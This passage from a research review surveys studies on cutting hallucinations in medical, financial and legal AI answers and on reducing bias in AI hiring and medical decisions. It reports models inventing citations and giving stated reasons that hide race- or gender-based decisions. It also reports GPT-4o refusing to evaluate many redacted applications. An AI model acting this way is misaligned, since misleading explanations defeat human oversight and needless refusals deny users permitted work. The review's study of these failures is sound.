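Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, measured where retrieval fails. The open-weight Llama-3.1-8B and the proprietary GPT-4o each answered 200 medical questions with and without retrieval. The researchers broke expert answers into 1,924 essential facts. Eighteen medical experts then checked which of these facts appeared in the retrieved passages and in the models' answers.

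The search fetched 16 passages for each question. On average, only 21.8% of them were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. Llama then cited only 27.4% of the relevant passages it received. About a third of its references matched no retrieved passage. The researchers checked a sample of these and could not confirm the existence of 77% of them.

Retrieval made the answers slightly worse overall. The share that experts rated factual fell from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama and from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o. When the search found the passage supporting an essential fact and Llama cited it, Llama included that fact more often than without retrieval (57.1% compared with 51.9%). When the search missed the passage, Llama included the fact less often (39.4% compared with 46.7%), so the other passages seem to have displaced facts it would otherwise have mentioned. In answering a question about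 whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama used retrieved passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy.

Kim and colleagues then had the model write out its tentative reasoning, which the system used as the search query, and added a filter trained on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval.

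| Model | Exam questions, ordinary retrieval | Exam questions, improved retrieval | Published cases, ordinary retrieval | Published cases, improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o (proprietary) | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (proprietary) | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The study tested nine models, seven of them open-weight. Ordinary retrieval lowered accuracy on the exam questions for six of the nine. The improved version beat ordinary retrieval for all nine, but the two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B, did no better with it than without retrieval. These two had probably already learned most of what the passages contained. The study didn't test material that would be new to them, such as a hospital's own protocols or a guideline published last month.

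Even with the improved system, 36% of the passages Llama cited were irrelevant. Basing searches on the model's own reasoning can also repeat its mistakes. In one child's case, the model's initial reasoning pointed to parvovirus, so the search focused on it and missed the evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis.

Retrieval helps more when a model knows less about the subject. *Optimizing Medical Question-Answering Systems* (2025) reports that retrieval cut factual errors from 35% to 14% in 100 answers from a fine-tuned Llama 2, a much older model. Similarly, a search tool helped most models with Thai law, which they knew poorly. A bank or hospital should test the same model with and without retrieval on its own questions before assuming that the documents help.

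Retrieval can also supply examples of past mistakes. In *Med-HEAL* (2026), adding earlier wrong answers and their corrections to prompts improved five open-weight models' results on questions about patient notes by 1% to 9%. One of the models, BioMistral-7B, can process only about 4,000 tokens at a time, so a long discharge note left little room for the examples.

### Checking answers claim by claim

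A second system can check an answer after the model has written it. In *FinGround*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) built such a system for questions about company filings. It splits each answer into single claims and sorts them into six types, including numerical, regulatory and computational. It then compares each claim with the filing and rewrites any that the filing contradicts or doesn't support.

The sorting matters because a computed figure may not appear anywhere in the filing. Suppose an answer gives a company's gross margin as 64.2%, and the filing lists revenue of $500 million and cost of sales of $188 million. A checker that looks for matching text would find no margin to compare with the answer. FinGround picks the gross margin formula from a library of 47 formulas, takes the two figures from the table and calculates (500 − 188) / 500 = 62.4%, so it marks the claim as wrong.

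The checker is a version of the open-weight Llama-3-8B that Guo and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's judgements. On a test set of 1,200 financial answers, it found 90.2% of the false claims, and 92.7% of the claims it flagged were false. It found only 71.4% of errors when the stated number was within 5% of the true one.

The researchers gave FinGround and GPT-4o the same retrieved text to separate the effect of checking from that of better retrieval. On FinQA, a set of questions about S&P 500 companies' reports, 3.6% of FinGround's claims were hallucinated, compared with 11.3% of GPT-4o's. Checking removed unsupported claims but did not increase the share of questions answered correctly, which was 75.1% for FinGround and 75.8% for GPT-4o.

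Rewriting also introduced new errors into 4.1% of a sample of 300 rewritten claims. In a four-week pilot at a financial firm, 24 analysts put 1,847 questions to the system and reported 27 hallucinations that it had missed. The pilot had no comparison group, and the analysts could report only the errors they noticed.

#### When most answers are true

As with the automatic graders described earlier, false alarms are a bigger problem when errors are rare. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and 5% of the answers are false. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the false answers (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90% of the true ones (its specificity).

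| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| True answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags (32%) are right. If 1% of the answers were false, 9 of 108 flags would be right. The detector is still useful to a bank whose staff check every flag, because they read 140 answers instead of 1,000 and only 0.6% of the unflagged answers are false. It is riskier if software rewrites every flagged answer. If 4.1% of the rewrites introduced an error, the system would add about six errors, more than the five that the detector missed.

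#### An audit of a medical checker

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) found both problems in practice in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. They used proprietary OpenAI models to answer 160 heart-disease questions, check each claim against European guidelines and rewrite the claims that failed. They ran the questions three times with each of four search set-ups, producing 1,920 answers. The researchers then reviewed all 606 claims that the checker had flagged on its first pass.

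Of the flagged claims, 284 (47%) contradicted the guidelines. Another 235 were correct but wrongly flagged, and the rest agreed with another source or edition. Counting every flag as an error would therefore give about twice as many hallucinations as the checker correctly flagged. Rewriting caused 17 of the 49 genuine errors still flagged in the final answers.

The checker was also inconsistent. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the known errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. A firm could therefore catch more errors by running its checker several times, but it would also get more false alarms.

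Masimov and colleagues report genuine errors in 1.7% of the final answers, but this figure leaves out errors in claims that the checker accepted. A doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts, and the results suggested that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%). That would be about 450 claims, more than the 284 that the checker caught. Many of these errors would be small, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170.

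*Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that uses fixed rules instead of a language model. It compares negations, dates and numbers in a summary with the patient's record. The same input always gets the same verdict, so a hospital can trace why the checker flagged a statement. On 3,786 statements from summaries by a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the checker's precision was 0.89 and its recall was 0.82.

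#### Long filings and different kinds of error

Annual reports can run to hundreds of pages, which makes it harder to check a model's answers against them. *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) uses company filings to test how well models detect hallucinations in long documents. Each question comes with a short passage and an answer that is either correct or hallucinated. The researchers then put the passage at the beginning, middle or end of a longer text from real filings, up to about 30,000 tokens. Detectors did worse as the text got longer. Fine-tuning an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters on similar data made it substantially better at detecting hallucinations.

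Some of that gain may not carry over to real work. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, compared 15,443 pairs of answers from the benchmark and found that the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the correct ones 35. A model trained on such data could learn to flag long answers without checking them against the filing. A bank can test for this by giving its detector long correct answers and short false ones.

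Chen and colleagues also generated nine kinds of hallucination, including wrong entities, numbers, dates and regulations, and tested a detector based on a language model. It was right on 80.2% of 4,086 examples, but it missed between 5.3% and 46.8% of the errors, depending on the kind. Surprisingly, it missed more answers that differed greatly from the correct one than answers that differed slightly. Its misses were unrelated to the length of the text, but *PHANTOM* gives better evidence on this because it varied the length while keeping the question the same.

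A redesigned detector scored 95.6%, but its instructions told it to compare each answer with the correct one, which a bank wouldn't have. The test examples also all seem to have been hallucinations, in which case the score doesn't measure false alarms. How the score varied between kinds of error is more useful, because a bank worried mainly about invented regulations needs to know how often its detector misses them.

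### Reading the model's activations

A firm that hosts an open-weight model can use the model's activations to look for errors in its answers. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this on errors that a model repeats consistently, which are the hardest to notice. Three open-weight models each answered about 6,100 FinQA questions. Wang collected eight more answers to each question, or to a sample of those the model had got right, and called the original answer confident if all eight agreed with it. By this measure, 19% of all answers from Qwen3-8B were confident and wrong.

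The detector, called a probe, is a weighted sum of the activations about two-thirds of the way through the network, averaged over the words of the answer. Wang trained it on answers marked right or wrong. The wrong answers were the models' own mistakes, whereas an earlier study used false answers from the test material. Running the probe takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes the activations anyway.

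The table compares the probe with signals from the model's output, such as the probabilities of its words or its own verdict on whether its answer is true. The two AUROC columns cover only confident answers, while the last two columns cover all answers. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Confident and wrong | AUROC, probe | AUROC, best output signal | Errors found by reviewing 20% of answers, probe | Same, model's own verdict |
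|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 0.77 | 0.62 | 45% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14% | 0.76 | 0.62 | 44% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 0.70 | 0.55 | 38% | 36% |

The probe's advantage over the output signals was largest for calculation errors and wrong signs. These are easy to miss because the model has often copied the right figures from the filing. But some of the probe's success comes from surface features of the text. In a smaller test, a probe trained on a version of Qwen3-8B with random weights, which has no learned knowledge, still reached 0.625.

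The probe helps reviewers decide which answers to read first, but it misses many errors. Qwen3-8B got about 300 of every 1,000 questions wrong. Reviewing the 200 answers the probe ranks as most suspicious would find about 135 of these errors, and about a fifth of the other 800 answers would still be wrong.

The probe also transferred poorly between datasets. When Wang trained it on FinQA and tested it on TAT-QA, another set of questions about company reports, or the reverse, AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, usually to below that of the output signals. The two sets are similar, as both contain questions about numbers in financial tables, so a probe trained on annual reports is even less likely to work on loan files. A bank would need to label a few thousand of its own model's answers as right or wrong, train a new probe on them, and probably repeat the work whenever it changes the model.

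### Training on corrected summaries

Fine-tuning can teach a model to guess, but whether it does depends heavily on the choice of training examples. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to turn hospital notes into discharge instructions. The model wrote a summary, an automatic detector marked unsupported statements, and the model revised them. This cycle was repeated several times if necessary.

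The researchers then used each original and its revision as a training pair. This method, called preference optimisation, raises the probability of the better text relative to the worse one. No doctor has to write or label the examples, and the trained model does not need a detector when it writes new summaries.

Clinicians who did not know which method had produced each summary counted the errors.

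| Method | Unsupported statements | Contradictions of the notes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned on doctors' instructions | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Revised without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revised with the better detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Trained on preference pairs | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Training on pairs nearly halved the errors, while ordinary fine-tuning on text written by doctors almost doubled them. A likely reason is that doctors include things they know about a patient that aren't in the notes, so the model learns to add details without a source. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its old discharge letters could have the same problem. The fine-tuned model's summaries were more fluent than the original model's, which would make the extra errors harder to notice.

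Preference training reduced only the number of unsupported statements. The number of contradictions, such as recording a drug as continued when the notes show that a doctor stopped it, stayed at eight. The counts are small, and Seethakantha and colleagues report the best of their detector variants, so the true gain may be smaller. The same training cut errors from 26 to 13 in Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 15 to 13 in Gemma 3 4B.

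### Abstention

Standard grading rewards guessing, so a firm that wants its model to abstain usually has to set this up itself. The simplest way is to withhold answers below a chosen confidence level. In the invented example below, a model answers 1,000 questions, 800 of them correctly.

| Minimum confidence | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
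| None | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 0 |
| 50% | 900 | 130 | 14% | 30 |
| 70% | 750 | 70 | 9% | 120 |
| 90% | 500 | 20 | 4% | 320 |

Each increase in the threshold removes more right answers per wrong answer than the last. Setting the threshold at 50% removes 70 wrong answers and 30 right ones. Raising it from 70% to 90% removes 50 wrong answers and 200 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a missing right one. A firm checking drug doses might accept that trade-off, but one sorting customer emails probably wouldn't.

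The method works only if confidence tracks accuracy, and in the Saudi law test the models were usually confident in their fabricated citations.

#### When the right case is missing

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested whether models abstain when none of the available legal authorities fits. Each of the 5,314 test items is an excerpt from a US court opinion that cites an earlier case. The model has to choose the earlier court's holding from five options, or answer that none of them is right. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

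Six ordinary language models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those items, with the open-weight GLM 5.3 Flash at 62%. Demir also tested four "decision models", a type introduced in September 2026 that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, TypeSafe's Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of those items, but also abstained in 26% of the items that did have a correct answer.

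Many law firms can't send client files to such services, so Demir trained the open-weight Qwen3-8B to do the task locally. One version learned from Jev's probabilities and another from the correct answers. Each took about 90 minutes to train on a single graphics processor.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Chose a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
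| Untrained | 21.8% | 58.1% | 43.6% |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 31.2% | 24.6% | 63.8% |
| Trained on correct answers | 38.1% | 7.2% | 74.9% |

The untrained model abstained on most items whether or not the right holding was there, which is why it looks the most careful in the first column. Its stated probabilities were off by about 50 percentage points on average. Training on Jev's probabilities or on the correct answers reduced this error to about 2.5 points, which makes a confidence threshold much more useful.

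The version trained on Jev's probabilities gave wrong citations in about 19% of all items, compared with about 20% for the version trained on correct answers. The first column makes this difference look larger because it leaves out cases where a model picked the wrong holding although the right one was available. The version trained on Jev's probabilities was more cautious, and achieved its small reduction by sending far more answerable questions to a lawyer. It would be the better choice only if a wrong citation were more than about 14 times as bad as an unnecessary check.

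Comparing a model's answers with those of a second model can also help select which ones a lawyer should check. Demir accepted an answer from the proprietary Gemini 3.8 Flash only when Perplexity's decision model chose the same option. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of items, and the share of correct answers barely changed, but lawyers would have to check 12.7% of items unnecessarily, up from 3%. The same rule reduced GLM 5.3 Flash's wrong citations from about a third of items to 12.8%.

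In these tests the passage came from a real opinion and the wrong options were real holdings. A lawyer's search can also return a case that a higher court has since overruled or one from the wrong jurisdiction, and Demir did not test whether the models would abstain when given such a case.

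## Trials of methods that reduce bias

The easiest way to try to reduce a model's bias is to instruct it not to discriminate. An employer can write such an instruction in minutes and add it to the prompt of any model, open-weight or proprietary. Employers can also remove names from applications, edit the model's activations, train the model further, or leave the final decision to a person. Most trials of these methods concern hiring.

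### Instructions not to discriminate

Two early trials, Tamkin et al. (2023) and Veldanda et al. (2023), found that adding a few sentences against discrimination to the prompt nearly eliminated the gaps between groups. The model read short invented scenarios or résumés that differed only in details signalling race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated these tests and then made them more realistic. They used 111 real résumés from information technology and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. The realistic prompts included a company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from the company's careers page. In some prompts, they also told the model to accept only about the top 10% of candidates. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from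 a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fairness. Two of the four explicitly prohibited both discriminating against disadvantaged groups and favouring them.

In the simple tests, the four open-weight models had racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. When the prompt described a job at Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points. Three proprietary models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points with the same company details. The largest average gap across the four instructions was 12 points, and single instructions produced gaps of up to 15. All the gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Gao and colleagues found gaps in the same direction in most of the newer models they tested.

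Meta's careers page includes language about diversity, which could have led the models to favour minority candidates. Karvonen and Marks removed those passages and tested the proprietary models again, but the gaps stayed about the same size.

Part of the explanation may be that the simple tests were too easy, since the open-weight models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates in them. With the realistic details, Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 87% to 40%, so many more candidates were probably borderline. An instruction that seems to work when most candidates are accepted may therefore fail when the employer has few interviews to offer.

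The prompt's effects were also hard to predict. The gap in the Meta test disappeared when the proprietary models had to give a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, but it returned when the prompt also required the top 10%.

#### What the stated reasons leave out

An employer who reads a model's explanations may not catch its bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the proprietary models' explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, in tests where the decisions showed a significant gap. They found no explanation that mentioned race or gender. They also found no mention of either in the explanations for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed.

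In one of these pairs, the résumé described about 20 years of technical work in the military. Claude accepted "Tamika Williams" because the skills would transfer to a private company. It rejected "Todd Baker" because the military background and lack of experience with recent technology might not put him in the top tier. Either explanation looks reasonable by itself, so a reviewer who saw only one would have no reason to suspect bias.

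Asking a model to give reasons for its decisions doesn't reliably reduce bias either. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested this method in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*. They also tested adding a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion, with an instruction to evaluate everyone fairly. The models tested included the open-weight Llama 2 and Mistral, and proprietary models from Google and OpenAI. Without either method, the models were more likely to hire women than men, but most recommended lower pay for women. Neither method consistently reduced these differences, and asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

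Gerszberg and colleagues measured bias with p-values, which depend on the number of cases as well as the size of the gap, so their results are better evidence that differences remained than of how much each method changed them. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of asking 18 models for reasons. When models compared two applicants, the average difference between the best- and worst-treated groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points with these requests, although some models improved.

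*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* by Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) found that telling models to ignore gender had little effect. Five models scored 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. On a ten-point scale, they scored the female versions 0.16 points higher. The difference was 0.02 points smaller when the models were told to disregard the name and not to infer gender from it, a change that chance could explain. With this instruction, the preference for women was smaller in DeepSeek-V3 but larger in Llama 3.3 70B, the two open-weight models tested.

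An instruction can still reduce bias. In the mortgage experiments, telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood halved its gap. But an employer needs to test an instruction inside the full prompt it will use. Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that even the wording of the job advert can matter.

### Removing names and other details

Redaction removes a name before the text reaches the model, whereas a model instructed to ignore a name can still read it. Hoffstedde and colleagues used OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small downloadable model that finds personal details and replaces them with a placeholder. The filter found every name in their résumés, and the advantage for women fell from 0.139 points to almost zero.

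The design guaranteed most of that success, because the male and female versions differed only in the name and became identical after redaction. Any remaining difference was noise. The models gave different scores to 17% of these identical pairs at temperature 0.

Redaction also made GPT-4o refuse to evaluate 42% of the applications, so the researchers had to leave the model out of the comparison. An employer should check that redaction doesn't make its model reject or skip applications.

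#### Identity without a name

Real résumés contain many clues to a candidate's race besides the name. Karvonen and Marks removed names and instead signalled race by adding membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard University or Morehouse College) or mostly White and in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). The open-weight models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges. An employer can't easily delete education from a résumé, because it is often a legitimate qualification.

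Languages and hobbies can also reveal an applicant's ethnicity and gender. Tan and colleagues added these details to 100 anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore, then asked models to guess both traits. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 means perfect identification, for the proprietary model Gemini 3 Flash.

| Details left in the résumé | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | about 0.97 | 0.47 |
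| Languages and activities | about 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | about 0.97 | 0.86 |
| All of these and hobbies | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Languages alone almost always revealed ethnicity. Every version with any clues included languages, so the test can't show whether the other details would have been enough without them.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested nine open-weight models of 8 to 36 billion parameters. All 620 of their résumés listed English as the only language. The clues to an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background came from descriptions of interests and community work. The models identified the intended background 76% of the time. They were right every time when the clues were explicit, and 9% to 69% of the time, depending on the model, when the clues were faint.

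Deleting the language field is therefore not enough. An employer could delete the whole section on interests, but applicants would lose any relevant experience it described. The employer would also have to delete the section from every résumé, because when Chen and Xiao made the models choose between two otherwise identical résumés, the models picked the one that kept the section about 60% of the time.

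A third experiment, *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), examined résumés that language models had written in German. After the researchers anonymised the text and made its wording gender-neutral, a classifier could still use a small set of recurring word choices to identify the gender in 67% of résumés from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Ethnicity was much harder to identify.

#### Whether the model acts on what it infers

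A model that can guess an applicant's background may not use the guess. In Chen and Xiao's screening test, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was smaller than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Their yes-or-no test is less informative because most of the models shortlisted everyone.

Tan and colleagues found that résumés with details associated with Chinese or White applicants generally did best, and those associated with Malay or Indian applicants did worst. Some hobbies could indicate useful skills, but the differences were similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. When only the stated language differed, the Chinese-associated résumé won most often in all four models tested, although none of the jobs required a language.

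The two studies used different clues and measured different things. In their shortlisting test, Tan and colleagues counted how often each group reached the highest score for a job. A difference of one point could therefore keep an applicant off the list while barely changing the group's average. An employer that interviews only the top scorers should check which groups reach the top score after redaction, as well as comparing average scores. It needs to know applicants' groups to do this, so it should keep the redacted details in a separate file that the model can't read.

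### Editing activations

A firm that holds the weights can also intervene inside the model. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* showed that a credit model's activations can contain a racial signal even when its decisions are nearly equal. Karvonen and Marks tried to neutralise such signals with affine concept editing, which moves every applicant's activations to the midpoint between two groups. It has four steps:

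1. **Group means.** Run the model on texts that differ in the signalled race or gender, and average the activations for each group at each layer. The researchers used Tamkin and colleagues' invented scenarios for this, not the résumés in the hiring test.
2. **Scaled direction.** Subtract one group's average from the other's. Divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that numbers which vary widely anyway count for less, then rescale the whole list to length 1.
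3. **Midpoint.** Calculate each group's projection, which is its position along this direction. To do so, multiply each number in the group's average by the matching number in the direction and add up the products. The target is halfway between the two projections.
4. **Shift.** While the model reads a real application, move its activations along the direction until their projection equals the target.

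The last step uses the formula

new activations = old activations − (projection − target) × direction

and the model applies it at every layer and for every token, once for race and once for gender.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose group A's average is (1.8, 2.4), group B's is (0.6, 0.8), and both numbers have a standard deviation of 1. The difference is (1.2, 1.6), which has a length of 2, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Group A's projection is 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 2.4 = 3, and group B's is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. The target is therefore 2. The table shows one application under a name from each group.

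| | Name from group A | Name from group B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations before | (2.00, 2.25) | (0.80, 0.65) |
| Projection before | 3 | 1 |
| Shift | −1 × (0.6, 0.8) | +1 × (0.6, 0.8) |
| Activations after | (1.40, 1.45) | (1.40, 1.45) |
| Projection after | 2 | 2 |

The two versions become identical in this example because they differed only along this direction. Real pairs also differ in other ways that the edit does not remove, so some bias can remain.

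A simpler method sets the projection to zero instead of the midpoint. In the example, that would put both applications outside the range between the two groups' averages. In early trials, the method worked on Gemma 2 and Mistral, but it made the Gemma 3 models stop giving valid answers.

#### Results and costs

Affine editing typically reduced the gaps in the realistic tests to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. It also reduced the gap in the college test, although the researchers had calculated the racial direction from entirely different texts. This suggests that the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' prestige or location.

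The table shows the edit's side effects. MMLU is the broad knowledge test used in the compression experiments, and the acceptance rates come from the realistic hiring test. All figures are percentages.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
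| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

Gemma 3 12B lost the most knowledge, and its acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain a rise this large. If two equally large groups have acceptance rates 12 points apart and both move to a rate somewhere between them, the overall average changes by at most 6 points. An employer that used the edited model would need to reset its cut-off and check whether the model still picked the best candidates, which the study did not measure.

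The trial covered only Black and White candidates and men and women. It did not test other ethnic groups, age, disability, pregnancy or combinations of characteristics. The prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, and the results may not carry over to loans or medical care. In medicine, an edit that hides a patient's sex could also cause clinical errors, because sex is relevant to many diagnoses.

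Activation editing is promising, but only one strong trial supports it so far, and no independent team appears to have repeated that trial. In the closest earlier work, Nguyen and Tan used a different method to remove racial information from Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their method reduced bias by about half but worked poorly when the prompt's format changed. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) presents a newer technique and tests it on stored representations of texts such as short biographies, but doesn't test whether it makes a working model's hiring decisions fairer. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) reports that activation editing is less widely adopted than other remedies.

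### Training on preferred answers

Training changes a model's weights once, whereas activation editing has to be repeated every time the model runs. In *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024) used preference optimisation, the training method that reduced unsupported statements in clinical summaries, to make medical answers depend less on a patient's identity.

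They started with about 1,500 medical questions that did not mention the patient's race or gender. A proprietary Gemini model, acting as the teacher, answered each one. The researchers then added a randomly chosen identity to the question, and the model in training answered this version twice. Software compared both answers with the teacher's and labelled the one closer in meaning as the better answer. Training on these pairs then minimised the following loss:

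loss = −log σ(β × (average log-probability of the better answer − average log-probability of the other) − γ)

The averages are per token, so an answer doesn't gain or lose simply by being long. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, β sets how strongly differences count, and γ is the lead the better answer should have. No one had to label answers as fair or unfair.

The researchers trained two general models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and two medical ones, Meditron 7B and OpenBioLLM 8B. They tested each before and after on three sets of cases:

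- **Pain treatment.** Meditron had significant differences between groups before training and none afterwards. Differences shrank for all four models, most of all for Llama and Gemma.
- **Scans and referrals.** Before training, OpenBioLLM's probability of recommending a scan differed by more than 15 percentage points between some groups in 6 of 10 cases, and by 35 points in one. These differences were not statistically significant overall. Training reduced them.
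- **Judgements about emergency patients.** OpenBioLLM's ratings differed significantly between most pairs of groups. After training, chance could explain the differences that remained.

Accuracy on 500 questions about medical research did not fall much. The method also worked, though slightly less well, when each model acted as its own teacher, so a hospital could run it without sending anything to Google.

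Poulain and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the ranking step. Both answers to a question may be fair, or both unfair, but the method ranks the one that more closely resembles the teacher's answer higher. It could therefore teach a model to give every patient the same wrong answer. The researchers also gave the teacher no information about the patient, so they had to choose questions for which identity should make no difference. Otherwise, a model could learn to ignore sex in a question about pregnancy, which would be dangerous.

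It is unclear how much this training would help a current model. Young and Matthews tested models without it on the same pain cases and found little difference by race or sex. In recent triage audits, the larger effects came from housing and income, which this trial did not cover.

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) adds a fairness constraint to the reward model used in training. Developers often train a reward model on people's ratings of answers and then use its scores to train the language model, so prejudice in the ratings can reach the final model. In tests on three language models, the method significantly reduced biased answers to the BBQ questions without lowering quality.

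BBQ states each person's identity outright. *Fairness Pruning* notes that it may therefore miss bias that appears only when a model infers identity from indirect signals. A lender or employer would still need to repeat its matched-case audit after such training.

### Human review

Many employers rely on a person to catch any bias the model still has. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. They tested that safeguard with 528 people in the United States, who completed 1,526 usable screening tasks.

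In each task, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any task in which a participant chose that person. In the remaining tasks, participants therefore picked two candidates from one group and one from the other.

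Participants first chose without advice, then with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had set. Some recommendations were balanced, some leaned towards one group, and some recommended only one group. Those that leaned towards one group either reproduced or reversed the preferences of three open-weight models built on Mistral 7B.

The table shows how often the advice favoured White candidates and the estimated chance that participants chose more White candidates than others.

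| Advice | High-paid jobs: advice | High-paid jobs: people | Low-paid jobs: advice | Low-paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Leaned towards White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Leaned towards other candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Only other candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

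Without advice or with balanced advice, participants showed no significant preference. When the advice leaned toward one group, their choices did not differ significantly from it. When it recommended only one group, they resisted slightly but still followed it about 90% of the time for high-paid jobs.

Scepticism about the advice did not reliably protect participants from its influence. Among those who later said the recommendations were unimportant, one-sided advice that went against common stereotypes (only non-White candidates for high-paid jobs, or only White candidates for low-paid ones) still changed choices by an average of 49 percentage points. One-sided advice that matched the stereotypes changed this group's choices by an average of 4 points. Earlier hiring experience made no detectable difference.

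These figures probably exaggerate how closely a recruiter would follow a model. The qualified candidates were equally good, so participants gave up nothing by accepting the advice, and they faced no consequences for a bad choice. The sample came from an online panel, and all the candidates had men's names. But recruiters also work quickly and often find applicants near a cut-off hard to tell apart.

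#### What helped reviewers

Having participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates showed some promise. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures, as a sign of unconscious associations, in this case between race and social status. The half of participants who took it first were about 13 percentage points more likely to choose Black or Hispanic candidates for high-paid jobs and about 13 points less likely to choose Asian candidates for low-paid jobs.

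Both changes went against common stereotypes. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The result doesn't show that the test made people rely less on the AI's advice. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies could include such tests in hiring training, along with education about AI's limits. On this evidence, neither is enough to make human review a reliable safeguard.

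The researchers argue in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short for this reason. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of recruitment systems, so employers there have to make that oversight effective. One option is to have recruiters record their own choices before they see the model's. The experiment did not test this, but an employer could, by showing some reviewers the recommendations at the start and others only after they have recorded their choices. The employer could also put a few deliberately biased recommendations in practice files and measure how many the reviewers catch.
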